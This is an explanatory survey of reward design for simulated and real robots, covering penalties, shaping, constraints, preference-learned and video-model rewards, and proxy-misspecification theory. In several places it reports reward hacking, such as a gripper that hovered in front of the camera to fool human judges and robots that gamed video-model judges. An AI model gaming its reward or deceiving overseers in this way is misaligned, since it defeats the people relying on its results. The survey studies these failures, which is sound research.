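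In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that, under their assumptions, a large enough finite penalty for failure makes the optimal policy avoid failure whenever that is still possible. Increasing the penalty further does not make the policy worse at its task. They also note that designers often cannot calculate the smallest sufficient penalty.

A very large penalty can discourage a robot from trying to walk while it is still learning. The result above suggests choosing such a penalty, but it is about optimal policies. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step by standing and 2 by walking, and that a failed attempt to walk ends in a fall at step 10. With a discount factor of 0.98 and no penalty for falling, trying to walk has the higher expected return if it succeeds at least 39 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 227, it must succeed at least 81 per cent of the time.

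Larger penalties for falling can also change the best policy if even a skilled robot sometimes falls, for example because of random pushes. If walking always carries some risk of falling and standing does not, a large enough penalty makes standing the best policy.

### Multiplying posture by speed

When a reward adds speed and posture together, enough speed can make up for bad posture. The two-legged walker in the DeepMind Control suite has a reward that multiplies them instead. Its published code amounts to

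posture = (3 × height score + uprightness) / 4

reward = posture × (1 + 5 × speed score) / 6

All the scores range from 0 to 1. The height score is 1 when the torso is at least 1.2 metres above the ground. The uprightness score is 1 for a vertical torso, 0.5 for a horizontal one and 0 for an upside-down one. In the walking task, the speed score rises steadily from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 1 metre per second, and stays at 1 for higher speeds.

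| Behaviour | Posture | Speed score | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on two legs at 1 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hops on one leg at 1 m/s, torso high and upright | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stands still | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Slides along flat on the ground at 1 m/s | about 0.13 | 1 | about 0.13 |
| Lies flat and still | about 0.13 | 0 | about 0.02 |

A walker that slides along the ground earns less reward than one that stands still, however fast it slides. An upside-down walker near the ground earns almost no reward.

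The one-legged gait scores the same as ordinary walking because neither factor measures how the robot uses its legs. This is consistent with *PEBBLE*, where a Walker with a one-legged gait achieved the maximum scores. A third factor for symmetry could give the two gaits different scores, but the designer would have to think of including it.

Multiplication also makes learning harder for a walker that has fallen. Speeding up from 0 to 1 metre per second adds about 0.83 to the reward of an upright walker but only about 0.10 to that of one lying flat. The fallen walker therefore gets little reward for moving until it learns to get up.

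### Why potential-based shaping cannot penalise a flip

Reward shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning, can introduce new loopholes. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) recounts how a simulated cyclist was rewarded for progress towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start.

They prove that one form of extra reward never changes which policies are best:

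extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The potential, Φ, is a number the designer assigns to each state, such as minus the distance to the goal. The cyclist would gain by approaching the goal and lose by riding away. Adding up the discounted extra rewards over an episode cancels the intermediate potentials and leaves only minus the potential of the starting state. If the episode can end early, the final state must have a potential of 0. The policy cannot change the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

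The same cancellation means that this kind of shaping cannot supply a missing penalty. Suppose a designer gives HalfCheetah a potential of 0 when it is upright and −10 when it is on its back. With a discount factor of 0.98, flipping over costs 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. But on every later step on its back, the robot receives

0.98 × (−10) − (−10) = 0.2

If the episode is treated as endless, these small rewards have a total discounted value of 9.8 at the moment of the flip, which exactly cancels the penalty. The shaping may still help the robot learn to stay upright because it penalizes a flip immediately. But if the original reward gives a flipped runner and an upright one the same return, the shaped reward does too.

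Ng and colleagues also prove that any other extra reward based on the current state, the action and the next state changes the best policy in some environments. A designer who wants flipping to count as worse has to change the task's reward itself.

### The reward list of a real four-legged robot

Rewards for real legged robots are much longer than Gymnasium's. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, without further training. The robot's task was to follow commands for forward, sideways and turning speed. Its reward had 19 terms:

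| What the terms are for | Terms, with their weights |
|---|---|
| Following the command | Forward and sideways speed (5), turning speed (5) |
| Stepping regularly | Gait pattern (10), time in the air (5), foot clearance (5), uneven air times between feet (−1) |
| Keeping the body steady | Tilt (−5), rolling and pitching (−2) |
| Placing the feet cleanly | Slipping (−1), force on the feet (−0.00002) |
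| Keeping the legs off the ground | Thigh contact (−10), calf contact (−1) |
| Moving the joints gently | Abrupt changes of action (−1.5), deviation from the standing pose (−0.75), joint velocity (−0.015), torque (−0.0005), joint acceleration (−0.0002) |
| Respecting the joints' limits | Position limit (−100), velocity limit (−10) |

Only the first two terms describe the task. The term for forward and sideways speed is

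5 × exp(−|commanded velocity − actual velocity|)

The velocity term gives 5 for a perfect match and about 1.8 to a robot that stands still when told to move at 1 metre per second. The gait term has twice the weight of the velocity term. It rewards the robot for moving some feet together and others at different times, so it directly addresses the one-legged gaits that the standard Walker2d reward does not penalize. The clearance term encourages the robot to lift its feet about 8 cm.

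Dowdy and Chagas Vaz chose several terms and weights to correct faults in earlier training runs. The robot had briefly driven its joints to their limits, so the researchers gave the joint-limit penalty a large weight. Its calves had scraped the ground when it walked backwards, so the researchers penalised that contact. They also penalised force on the feet to soften the robot's steps and reduce the risk of damage.

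The weights are hard to compare because the terms use different units. The force penalty has a very small weight, but the formula squares the force on each foot. A Go1 weighs about 13 kg, so the penalty for standing on four feet is about 0.08 per step. The penalty for landing on one foot with a force of 300 newtons is 1.8, over a third of the maximum reward for following the commanded speed.

The finished robot reached 2 metres per second and followed commands about as well as the manufacturer's controller. It stumbled but stayed upright after three successively harder kicks. The list evidently works for this robot, but Dowdy and Chagas Vaz do not report removing terms one at a time, so it is unclear which ones are necessary.

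#### When a penalty becomes a reward

The right terms depend on the task. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Berkeley Humanoid*, penalised vertical speed when they trained a two-legged robot to walk. To make it hop, they rewarded upward speed instead and removed the limits on its knees and on the forward swing of its hips. They also trained it to hop on one leg, which counts as a fault in most walking tasks, by penalising contact between the other leg and the ground.

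A term may need to change during training. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a penalty for vertical speed to help a Unitree Go2 learn to walk. They reduced the penalty to zero once the robot walked stably, because rough ground makes any robot move up and down. They also added a term to stop the robot's thighs from splaying outwards at high speed, and increased the weight of the body-height term to stop its body from sagging.

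Wu and colleagues warn that a high training reward often does not guarantee stability on a real robot, so they score policies separately in a second simulator. On stairs, the training simulator predicted a turning accuracy score of 0.57 out of 1, and the second simulator predicted 0.25. The real robot scored 0.27.

#### Could a better simulator replace the extra terms?

In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues (2024) trained the humanoid robot Digit with a survival bonus and rewards for following speed commands. They say these should in principle be enough to learn good walking, but they added terms for energy use, foot timing, symmetry and other qualities because their simulations do not include effects such as battery life and hardware damage.

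Simulating these effects would help more with damage that stops the robot immediately than with slow wear or a battery that runs out after an hour. Digit's policy chooses 50 actions a second, and training used a discount factor of 0.99, so a loss ten seconds ahead counts for less than 1 per cent of its full weight. To make the robot save its battery, the designer would still need an immediate penalty for energy use or a much higher discount factor.

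### Why robots that track a speed take many small steps

One of the added terms, air time, corrects the speed reward's bias towards short steps. A long stride makes a robot's body speed up, slow down and bob. The speed reward compares actual speed with commanded speed at every time step, so the robot loses reward for these changes in speed even if its average speed is exactly right. In Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's formula, an error of 0.1 metres per second reduces the speed reward by about 10 per cent.

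Many tiny steps keep the body's speed more even. Rudin and colleagues say that robots trained to follow a target speed tend to take such steps for this reason, so designers have to reward longer or higher ones. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's air-time term subtracts 0.175 seconds from the time each foot spends in the air, so steps with less air time than this lower the reward and steps with more raise it.

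Rudin and colleagues removed the cause instead. They gave the robot a target 1 to 5 m away and six seconds to get there, and rewarded its position only during the last second:

reward = 1 / (1 + distance to target²)

Speeding up and slowing down on the way no longer cost any of this reward, and the robot learned longer, smoother steps without an air-time term. It could also slow down before an obstacle or jump across a gap. In simulation, they measured the hardest terrain that each policy crossed in at least 95 per cent of trials:

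| Terrain | Speed rewarded at every step | Closeness rewarded at every step | Closeness rewarded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, step height | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The middle column suggests that giving the robot a target instead of a speed explains only part of the improvement. A robot rewarded at every step for being close to the target does best by rushing there. Rudin and colleagues did not run this version on the real robot because its aggressive movements could have damaged the hardware.

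The new reward had loopholes too. If the rewarded period was too short, the robot jumped or leaned towards the target at the last moment, which would make a real robot crash. Discounting also encouraged the robot to wait and then sprint, because effort was penalised less late in the episode. Rudin and colleagues made the rewarded period long enough that the robot had to stop at the target, and they penalised it for standing still more than half a metre away.

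Training also became less reliable, and a different random seed could make a run fail. Each successful robot learned to walk in only one direction relative to its body and turned around instead of stepping sideways or backwards. Changing the task removed one corrective term, but the formula still included penalties for torque, collisions and other faults.

### Gait rewards that stopped a robot from climbing stairs

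In *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that direct rewards for a good gait can interfere with the task. Their six-legged robot often neglected two of its legs during training. They therefore rewarded it for lifting and lowering each foot on schedule, placing it near a calculated position and raising it to a set height. On flat ground, the robot learned to walk by moving three legs at a time.

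On rough ground, the same gait rewards prevented the robot from learning to cross obstacles. A robot climbing stairs may have to lift a foot early, raise it higher than usual or keep it on the ground longer, and the rewards penalise all of these changes. Li and colleagues conclude that the rewards constrained the robot too tightly for it to explore.

They also tested controllers on a real Go1 with different step heights. The basic reward covered speed, stability, smooth movement and safety:

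| Step height | Basic reward | Basic reward plus gait rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 60% success | 20% success |
| 15 cm | 40% success | 0% success |
| 20 cm | 40% success | 0% success |

A third version used a style reward learned from recordings of the robot walking on flat ground, and it succeeded every time. These percentages come from only five sets of trials, but the gait rewards did worse at all three heights.

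The reward weights may have been part of the problem. When three of the robot's six feet are in the air and three are on the ground, the two gait rewards for foot timing can total up to 24 units, compared with 1.8 for following the speed command perfectly. The robot could therefore lose far more by stepping out of time than by failing to move forward. Li and colleagues tried several weights for the learned style reward but do not report doing the same for the gait rewards, so smaller gait rewards might have worked.

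### Constraints in place of penalties

Instead of penalizing an event, a designer can use a constraint to limit it. In the earlier example of policies P, Q and R, no weighted sum of speed and survival could rank Q first. Q does rank first if the designer asks for the fastest policy with a survival return of at least 90, because this requirement rules out R, and Q is faster than P.

According to a comment in OmniSafe, a code library for safe reinforcement learning, Gymnasium's survival bonus is a safety constraint built into the reward, and setting the bonus to 0 removes that constraint. The reward can then measure the task alone while the algorithm handles safety separately. A common method automatically adjusts the weight of a penalty for unsafe behavior, raising it while the robot exceeds the safety limit and lowering it once the robot is within the limit.

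The wording of a constraint affects whether the robot behaves as the designer intended. If survival only has to average 90 across episodes, the robot can choose P for half its episodes and R for the other half. Its survival return then averages (95 + 85) / 2 = 90, and its speed return averages 115, which is better than Q's 110. The robot meets the limit on average, but in the episodes where it chooses R, it is less safe than the designer intended.

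Constraints can greatly reduce the work of choosing weights. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) used them to train several kinds of legged robot while tuning only one reward coefficient. Limits are often easier to choose than weights because they have a physical meaning. For instance, a joint's maximum angle comes from the robot's design, but the design doesn't determine how large the penalty for exceeding it should be.

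*CaT: Constraints as Terminations for Legged Locomotion Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also penalizes the robot by taking away future reward. During training, breaking a constraint gives the robot a chance of losing all its later rewards, and that chance can be lower for a small violation than for a fall. The paper tests the method on Solo, a real four-legged robot, as it crosses obstacles.

But a constraint still covers only the events that someone has defined. A limit on torso tilt does nothing about a dragged leg.

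### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Designers usually find terms and weights by training a robot, watching what it does and adjusting the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) examined this practice using Hungry-Thirsty, a small test task that Muslimani and colleagues also used. In this task, an agent moves around a grid with food in one place and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its aim is to spend as little time hungry as possible.

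Booth and colleagues trained agents with different rewards, learning algorithms and algorithm settings. They found that a reward can be overfitted to an algorithm, meaning it works well with that algorithm or its settings but poorly with others. They saw signs of this when they watched experts design rewards for the task.

The experts also tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, although the algorithm maximises the total reward over time. As a result, some wrote rewards whose best policy did not do the task. For example, a walking robot might earn 1 for each time step it stays upright and 50 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. These values look sensible because reaching the goal earns more than a single step of standing. But a robot that reaches the goal in 200 steps earns about 250, while one that stands still for 1000 steps earns 1000.

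Hungry-Thirsty is much simpler than walking, so the study does not show how badly the rewards for legged robots are overfitted. Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that the training procedure matters for these robots too. When they gave their robot the full range of speed commands from the start, it often leapt about or moved its legs very rapidly. Starting with slow commands helped it learn a stable gait.

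The teams led by Rudin, Dowdy, Li, Liao and Radosavovic all trained their robots with proximal policy optimization, so their results don't show whether the same terms and weights would prevent the same faults under a different training algorithm.

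## Do human comparisons, recorded motion or learned reward models catch what the formula misses?

Penalties, bonuses and constraints all require a designer to name the unwanted event in advance. A neural network can instead learn the reward from examples, such as people's choices between video clips, recordings of good movement, or scored videos of arm tasks. Learned rewards can register falls and flips that nobody wrote into a formula, but they also have gaps because the examples leave things out.

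### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on a reward learned from comparisons. Three processes run side by side:

1. The robot practises, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the total learned reward.
2. People watch pairs of clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one, call them equal or say they cannot compare them.
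3. A neural network adjusts the learned reward to fit all the choices made so far.

The network fits the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the learned reward over the two clips. If the sums are equal, the formula gives each clip a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If R₁ is higher by 1, clip 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and if it is higher by 3, a 95 per cent chance. Training adjusts the network to minimise

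loss = −Σ [μ₁ × log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ × log P(clip 2 preferred)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person called the clips equal, both are 0.5. A choice the network gave a 95 per cent chance adds 0.05 to the loss, while one it gave a 5 per cent chance adds 3.0. If people keep choosing steady robots over falling ones, the network can reduce its loss by lowering the reward in states that occur during falls, so nobody has to define a fall.

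People sometimes click the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assume that one choice in ten is random. They also ask people to compare the pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward network disagree most. This might show people rare events such as falls more often than random selection would, but it made the results worse on some tasks.

Human comparisons can't determine what constant to add to the reward at every step. Any such constant raises R₁ and R₂ equally, so the probabilities stay the same, and a designer can't tell from people's choices whether an ordinary step should have a reward of 1 or −1. The sign matters when a fall ends the episode, because the robot can then avoid further negative rewards by falling early. A designer who combines a learned reward with early termination still has to choose the constant by hand.

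Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making all episodes the same length, though for another reason. Ending an episode when the robot falls gives it information about the task, and they wanted this information to come only from the judges. In the robots' hand-designed rewards, they replaced this early ending with a penalty for leaving the healthy range.

### What the robots learned from comparisons

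The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks from the Gym library. For most of them, the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the method. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared 700 pairs of clips. Christiano and colleagues also trained robots on the choices of a scripted teacher. Human choices were usually as useful as the scripted ones or slightly less useful.

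Ant was the exception, doing significantly better with human choices than with scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues think this is because they had asked the judges to prefer ants that were "standing upright". The hand-designed reward contained a similar bonus, but it helped less.

The scores were sums of the hand-designed reward, so the better score of the ant trained on human choices does not prove that this reward was wrong. The judges' preference for an upright posture made the task easier to learn. This preference came from the instructions, as in Kim and colleagues' labelling study. The human result is also from a single training run, while the scripted results are averages of five.

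Comparisons are more clearly useful for behaviours that have no formula. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. With 800 comparisons, a HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg, the goal here but a fault in *PEBBLE*'s Walker. The method doesn't favour ordinary gaits, so the result depends on what the judges look for.

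Judges also have to keep comparing clips throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. The choices in these tests came from a scripted teacher, so human error cannot explain the failure. Early clips don't show behavior the robot discovers later, such as sliding along on its hips, so nobody has had a chance to reject it.

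### What a judge cannot see

A person watching a video cannot tell how hard a robot's motors are working, although a formula can account for this with a single term. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from the hand-designed rewards because they could not expect human choices to reflect it.

Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated gripper that was trained from human feedback to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera instead. Hovering and grasping looked alike from that angle, so people approved of both, and the learned reward function rewarded both. Dharna and colleagues also list algorithms "bypassing human oversight on physical manipulation tasks" in their collection of cases.

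A formula that read the object's height from the simulator would not have rewarded the hovering gripper for lifting. A second camera at the side would probably also have exposed it. Human judgement therefore does not fully replace the simulator's measurements. People can recognise events that are hard to define, such as a clumsy gait, but they miss events hidden from their view, even ones the simulator can easily measure.

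### A reward that reads the whole clip

A fall may take up only a few frames of a three-second clip and still decide which clip a person prefers. Adding up the rewards with equal weight makes this hard to represent. Kim and colleagues designed the Preference Transformer to give some moments more weight than others. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each clip's plain sum with

clip score = Σₜ wₜ × r̂ₜ

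Here r̂ₜ is the learned reward at step t, and wₜ is that step's importance weight. The network calculates the score as follows:

1. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads the states and actions of a 100-step segment in order. Its output at each step depends on that step and all earlier ones.
2. A further layer converts each output into a reward, r̂ₜ. This reward can depend on the robot's history, so two identical postures can earn different rewards.
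3. The same layer compares every step with every other step, including later ones, to calculate the importance weights. The weights add up to 1.
4. The scores of the two segments go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training adjusts the rewards and weights together to fit the human choices.

In an invented example, one walker receives a reward of 1 per step for 95 steps and −1 per step for the five steps in which it falls. A slower, steady walker receives 0.8 at every step. With equal weights of 0.01, the falling walker scores 0.90 and the steady one 0.80. If the five steps of the fall carry half the total weight, the falling walker's score drops to 0, while the steady walker's stays at 0.80.

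But Kim and colleagues train the robot's policy using only r̂ₜ, calculated from the latest 100 steps, without the importance weights. In the example, the falling walker would still collect 90 points over the segment and the steady one 80. A network could therefore predict people's choices correctly and still reward the fall more than steady walking. To discourage falls, r̂ₜ itself has to drop far enough.

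Kim and colleagues show a segment in which an ant struggles to get out of a corner of the maze and then flips over. At the flip, the importance weight spikes and the learned reward drops. In a successful segment, the weight spikes when the ant turns towards the goal. These are two selected segments, and the judges were told to mark down fallen ants, but the examples show that the network can detect a flip without a reward term for it.

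#### Scores and human ratings

Kim and colleagues trained robots on several rewards from the same recordings. The learned Markovian reward in the table comes from a simpler network that weights every step equally. Scores for Hopper, Walker2d and the ant are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

| Tasks | Hand-designed reward | Preference Transformer | Learned Markovian reward |
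|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper and Walker2d (score) | 84.37 | 83.72 | 62.43 |
| Ant in a maze (score) | 58.79 | 49.35 | 20.16 |
| Grasping arm (success rate, %) | 78.56 | 74.66 | 72.81 |

The Hopper and Walker2d scores are calculated from the hand-designed reward, so they cannot show that the robots fell less or walked better.

Most of the 21-point gap between the two learned rewards also comes from one of the four datasets behind the average. On recordings from a partly trained Hopper, the Preference Transformer scored 84.54 and the Markovian reward 11.56. On the other three datasets, they averaged about 83 and 79. Their scores on Walker2d were almost equal, at about 91 and 90, even though the judges for this robot were told to mark down slipping and one-legged walking.

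A human evaluation gives more direct evidence. Over 40 trials, the researchers compared robots trained on different rewards, without knowing which was which, and preferred those trained with the Preference Transformer. However, all the trials used ants in mazes, and the ants trained with the Preference Transformer scored more than twice as high at reaching the goal as those trained on the Markovian reward. That could explain the preference even if they flipped just as often. A similar comparison for Walker2d, with falls and abnormal gaits counted separately, would test whether the learned reward catches what the formula misses.

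The double backflip better shows what comparisons can add. Hopper could not have learned the movement from its standard reward, because the tilt limit would have ended the episode. Kim and colleagues collected the 300 comparisons in three rounds of 100.

### Copying recorded movement

An engineer who has a recording of good walking can reward the robot for moving like the recording. The usual method is an adversarial motion prior, which trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell recorded movement from the robot's own. The harder the two are to tell apart, the more reward the robot earns.

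Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, used this method on a two-legged robot with 12 motors. Their discriminator looks at the robot's state at one step and the next, and produces a number, D. Training pushes D towards 1 for recordings of people and towards −1 for the robot. The robot then receives

style reward = α × max(0, 1 − (D − 1)² / 4)

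total reward = (1 − β) × style reward + β × task reward

The style reward is α when D is 1 and 0 when D is −1. For walking, α is 0.3 and β is 0.8, so the style reward contributes at most 0.06 per step.

Recordings of ordinary walking contain no falls or dragged legs, so the discriminator can learn to detect a dragged leg as a departure from the recordings, without a rule about legs. This can work well. Li and colleagues' Go1 climbed every test step with a style reward learned from recordings, but often failed with hand-written gait rewards.

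Wu and colleagues still used a hand-written reward alongside the recordings, with terms for speed, orientation, torso height, smooth movement, torque, knee collisions and foot height. They also rewarded the robot for following a preset pattern of joint angles and ended the episode when it fell. For goose-stepping, they added separate rewards for straight legs, lifted calves and kicking feet.

#### What the recordings leave out

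A recording of a person cannot show what would damage a particular robot. In *Learning to Walk in Costume*, Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) trained Cosmo, a 25 kg humanoid built to look like a film character. Its head makes up 16 per cent of its mass, and wide protective shells cover its body. The team adapted human movements to the robot's proportions without accounting for the shells, so the shells on its feet overlapped in the adapted movements.

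The team therefore kept hand-written terms for foot height, foot angle and stumbling, along with terms for smooth joint movement and following speed commands. When they removed either the foot-height or the stumbling term, the robot stepped faster and hit the ground with spikes of force that could have damaged the hardware. This happened even though the robot was still learning from recordings of normal walking.

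Human recordings did not cover the slow speeds at which the robot Cosmo starts to walk, so Flores Alvarez and colleagues added recordings of Cosmo under an existing controller. Without these added recordings, Cosmo took rapid steps and barely lifted its feet, and more hand-written reward terms did not correct this.

Giving more weight to style may also make the robot less safe. As the team raised the style coefficient from 0.4 to 0.9, the movement became more human-like, but the average safety score fell from 0.720 to 0.679. The scores varied by about 0.11 at each setting, though, so chance could account for the drop.

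#### When the recordings are too narrow

A style reward penalises any movement missing from the recordings, even a useful one. Wu and colleagues left it out for running and jumping because they expected it to discourage the large, fast leg movements these gaits need. They say the resulting policy outperformed one trained with the style reward for all five gaits. But the training curves they discuss compare goose-stepping with the style reward and jumping without it. The two gaits differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the recordings.

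The movement to copy can also be calculated. Janwani, Madabushi and Tucker (2025), in *NAVIGAIT*, computed 85 walking gaits for BRUCE, a small humanoid, using a mathematical model of its body. The engineer specifies step length, timing and foot clearance as constraints on this calculation. The training reward then needs only seven terms: three for following the computed gait, one for torque and three for smooth corrections.

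In 8192 simulated trials with random pushes, the robot fell less often than one trained without reference gaits. The method shifts design work from the reward to the constraints, which may be easier to design. But the robot is less likely to recover from a hard push by crossing one foot over the other, because none of the computed gaits includes that step and the training penalises large departures from them. Janwani and colleagues consider this a basic trade-off between predictable movement and new behaviour.

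### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the formula. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a simulated environment's source code and a short description of the task, then asked it to write reward functions as code. The system trained a policy with each function, scored the policy and returned the results to GPT-4, which wrote improved versions. The rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks.

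A language model may include terms that an engineer would forget, since published code contains many rewards for upright posture or gentle contact. But Eureka chooses between candidate rewards using a task score written by a person, which for the running robots is the distance covered. If one reward teaches a clean run and another teaches a slightly faster slide, Eureka chooses the second. The search improves rewards only as measured by the task score, so it cannot detect events that the score leaves out. The 83 per cent figure has the same limit because it is based on these scores.

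### Scoring a video of the robot

Outside a simulator, a robot arm often has no direct measurement of whether a cup is in the sink. Researchers have therefore tried using vision-language models to score the robot's progress. The model takes a video and a text instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and returns a progress score that serves as the reward.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of these models on 2831 videos of real robots. Each model scored the end of each video from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and its scores were compared with correct scores that people had checked. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69 on average, and the worst model by 1.61. Answering 3 every time would give an average error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally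 common.

They then used three judges to train a real arm on two tasks. The table gives the arm's success rate over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward, a model trained to score robots, was much more useful than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics in general. With only 20 trials, the gap between RoboReward and the human judge could be partly due to chance.

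#### Training on failures

Most collections of robot videos show successful attempts, so a model trained on them gets few examples of failure. Lee and colleagues created artificial failures by pairing successful videos with different instructions, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot counted as failing to put it on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short, before the task was finished.

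These examples reduced the average error of their smaller model from 1.45 to 0.85. With changed instructions alone, the error was 1.08. However, the examples made almost no difference on RoboArena, the part of the test with natural failures by real robots, where the error was 0.80 without the examples and 0.81 with them. This may be because all versions of the model had already trained on natural failures from the same type of robot.

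The artificial failures show the robot either doing something other than what it was told or partway through the task, but never actually failing. They can teach a model to recognise a wrong or incomplete task, but not a slipping cup. An earlier method, ReWiND, makes failures by rewinding demonstrations, and Lee and colleagues object that this disregards what the demonstrations contain. A lift played backwards also looks more like a careful lowering than a drop.

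The scoring rules also ignore mishaps along the way. An arm scores 5, the full mark, whenever the final state meets all the requirements, so it can drop a cup, pick it up again, put it in the sink and still score 5. It can also score 5 after knocking over a glass, if the instruction does not mention the glass.

#### Missed drops and false successes

A model that scores progress throughout the video can register a dropped object when it happens. *Robometer* (2026) presents one whose predicted progress rises as the arm carries an object and falls sharply after a drop or spill. The prediction levels off or fluctuates if the arm stalls or moves back and forth, and it stays low if the arm smoothly carries out the wrong task. The training signal can therefore penalize a drop without a hand-written drop detector. These are selected examples, so they show that the model can detect such failures but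 not how often it does.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) uses a video model's scores as a robot's only reward, and examines failures by comparing the model's judgement of success with the robot's true success. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini were the judges, the main failure was reward hacking, in which the robot learned behaviour that raised the predicted progress without completing the task. With the paper's own model, failures more often occurred even though the model correctly judged that the robot had not succeeded, because its scores were sometimes too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

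The paper names three errors that recur in all the models it reviewed:

- They miss brief events.
- They misjudge objects that the camera shows only partly.
- They give moderate scores when the scene merely resembles success, for example when the gripper is close to the object or lined up with it.

A model may miss a drop because it can be over in a fraction of a second. The partial view is the same weakness that let the hovering gripper fool a human judge. A score for being close to the object recreates the reaching term of a hand-designed reward, under which an arm could hover beside a cube for a whole episode. But here nobody chose to include the term, and nobody can find it by reading a formula.

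A separate model that checks for failures has similar trouble with position and orientation. *Guardian* (2025) presents one for robot arms and shows some of its mistakes. In one, the model misjudged the placement of a pot that the arm had moved to the correct side of the stove but put above the burner instead of below it. In others, it failed to compare the heights of objects or to notice that one was upside-down. Such a model could also approve Popov and colleagues' flipped Lego brick.

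## What do these cases show about proxy objectives that leave events out?

Hand-written formulas, recordings and learned reward models all leave events out, yet many of the robots trained on them move perfectly well. An omission leads to bad behaviour when three conditions hold together:

- The proxy omits something that matters.
- Some available behaviour gives that thing up and scores higher on the proxy than any behaviour that keeps it.
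- The optimiser, meaning the algorithm that searches for a high score, is strong enough to find that behaviour.

When a reward leaves out something the designer cares about, optimisation can select behaviour that scores well at the expense of what was left out. Suppose a robot has three sound gaits, at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, and can also slide on its belly at 1.8. The designer values each sound gait at its speed and the slide at nothing. Speed ranks the sound gaits correctly, so a designer who tested the reward only on ordinary walking would find no fault in it. But the slide is the fastest of the four movements, so maximising speed selects it.

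Adding more sound gaits that are slower than the slide would not change its first place in a ranking by speed. With 99 such gaits, there are 4950 pairs of movements, and speed misranks only the 99 pairs that include the slide, or 2 per cent.

### Attributes that compete for a resource

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a proxy covers only some of the attributes a designer cares about. In their model, the designer's utility rises with every attribute, but a shared limit prevents them from all rising together.

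One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose all four start at 5 and none can fall below 0. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, the system scores highest by cutting diversity and well-being to 0 and raising the other two to about 7.1 each. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

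Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a fixed point, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. They also prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level if two further conditions hold. Loosely, the conditions are that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

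These assumptions fit some robot problems better than others. In the model, giving up part of an omitted attribute always allows the proxy to increase. Harder impacts and larger torques may well make a robot faster but damage its hardware. Posture fits the model less well, because a runner that falls usually slows down too. A simulated fall also does limited harm, so the result about unlimited losses barely applies to it.

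The model also includes ways to use an incomplete proxy safely. One is to keep the omitted attributes unchanged, which is hard when nobody has listed them. Another is to update the proxy regularly to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the world changes slowly between updates and the robot gives up omitted attributes only to raise its proxy score. If the robot can also destroy them for almost no gain, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

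Engineers follow a similar procedure when they watch a simulated robot, add a reward term and train it again. They have an advantage over the designer in the model, because a bad gait in a simulator does no lasting harm.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. They define a proxy as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

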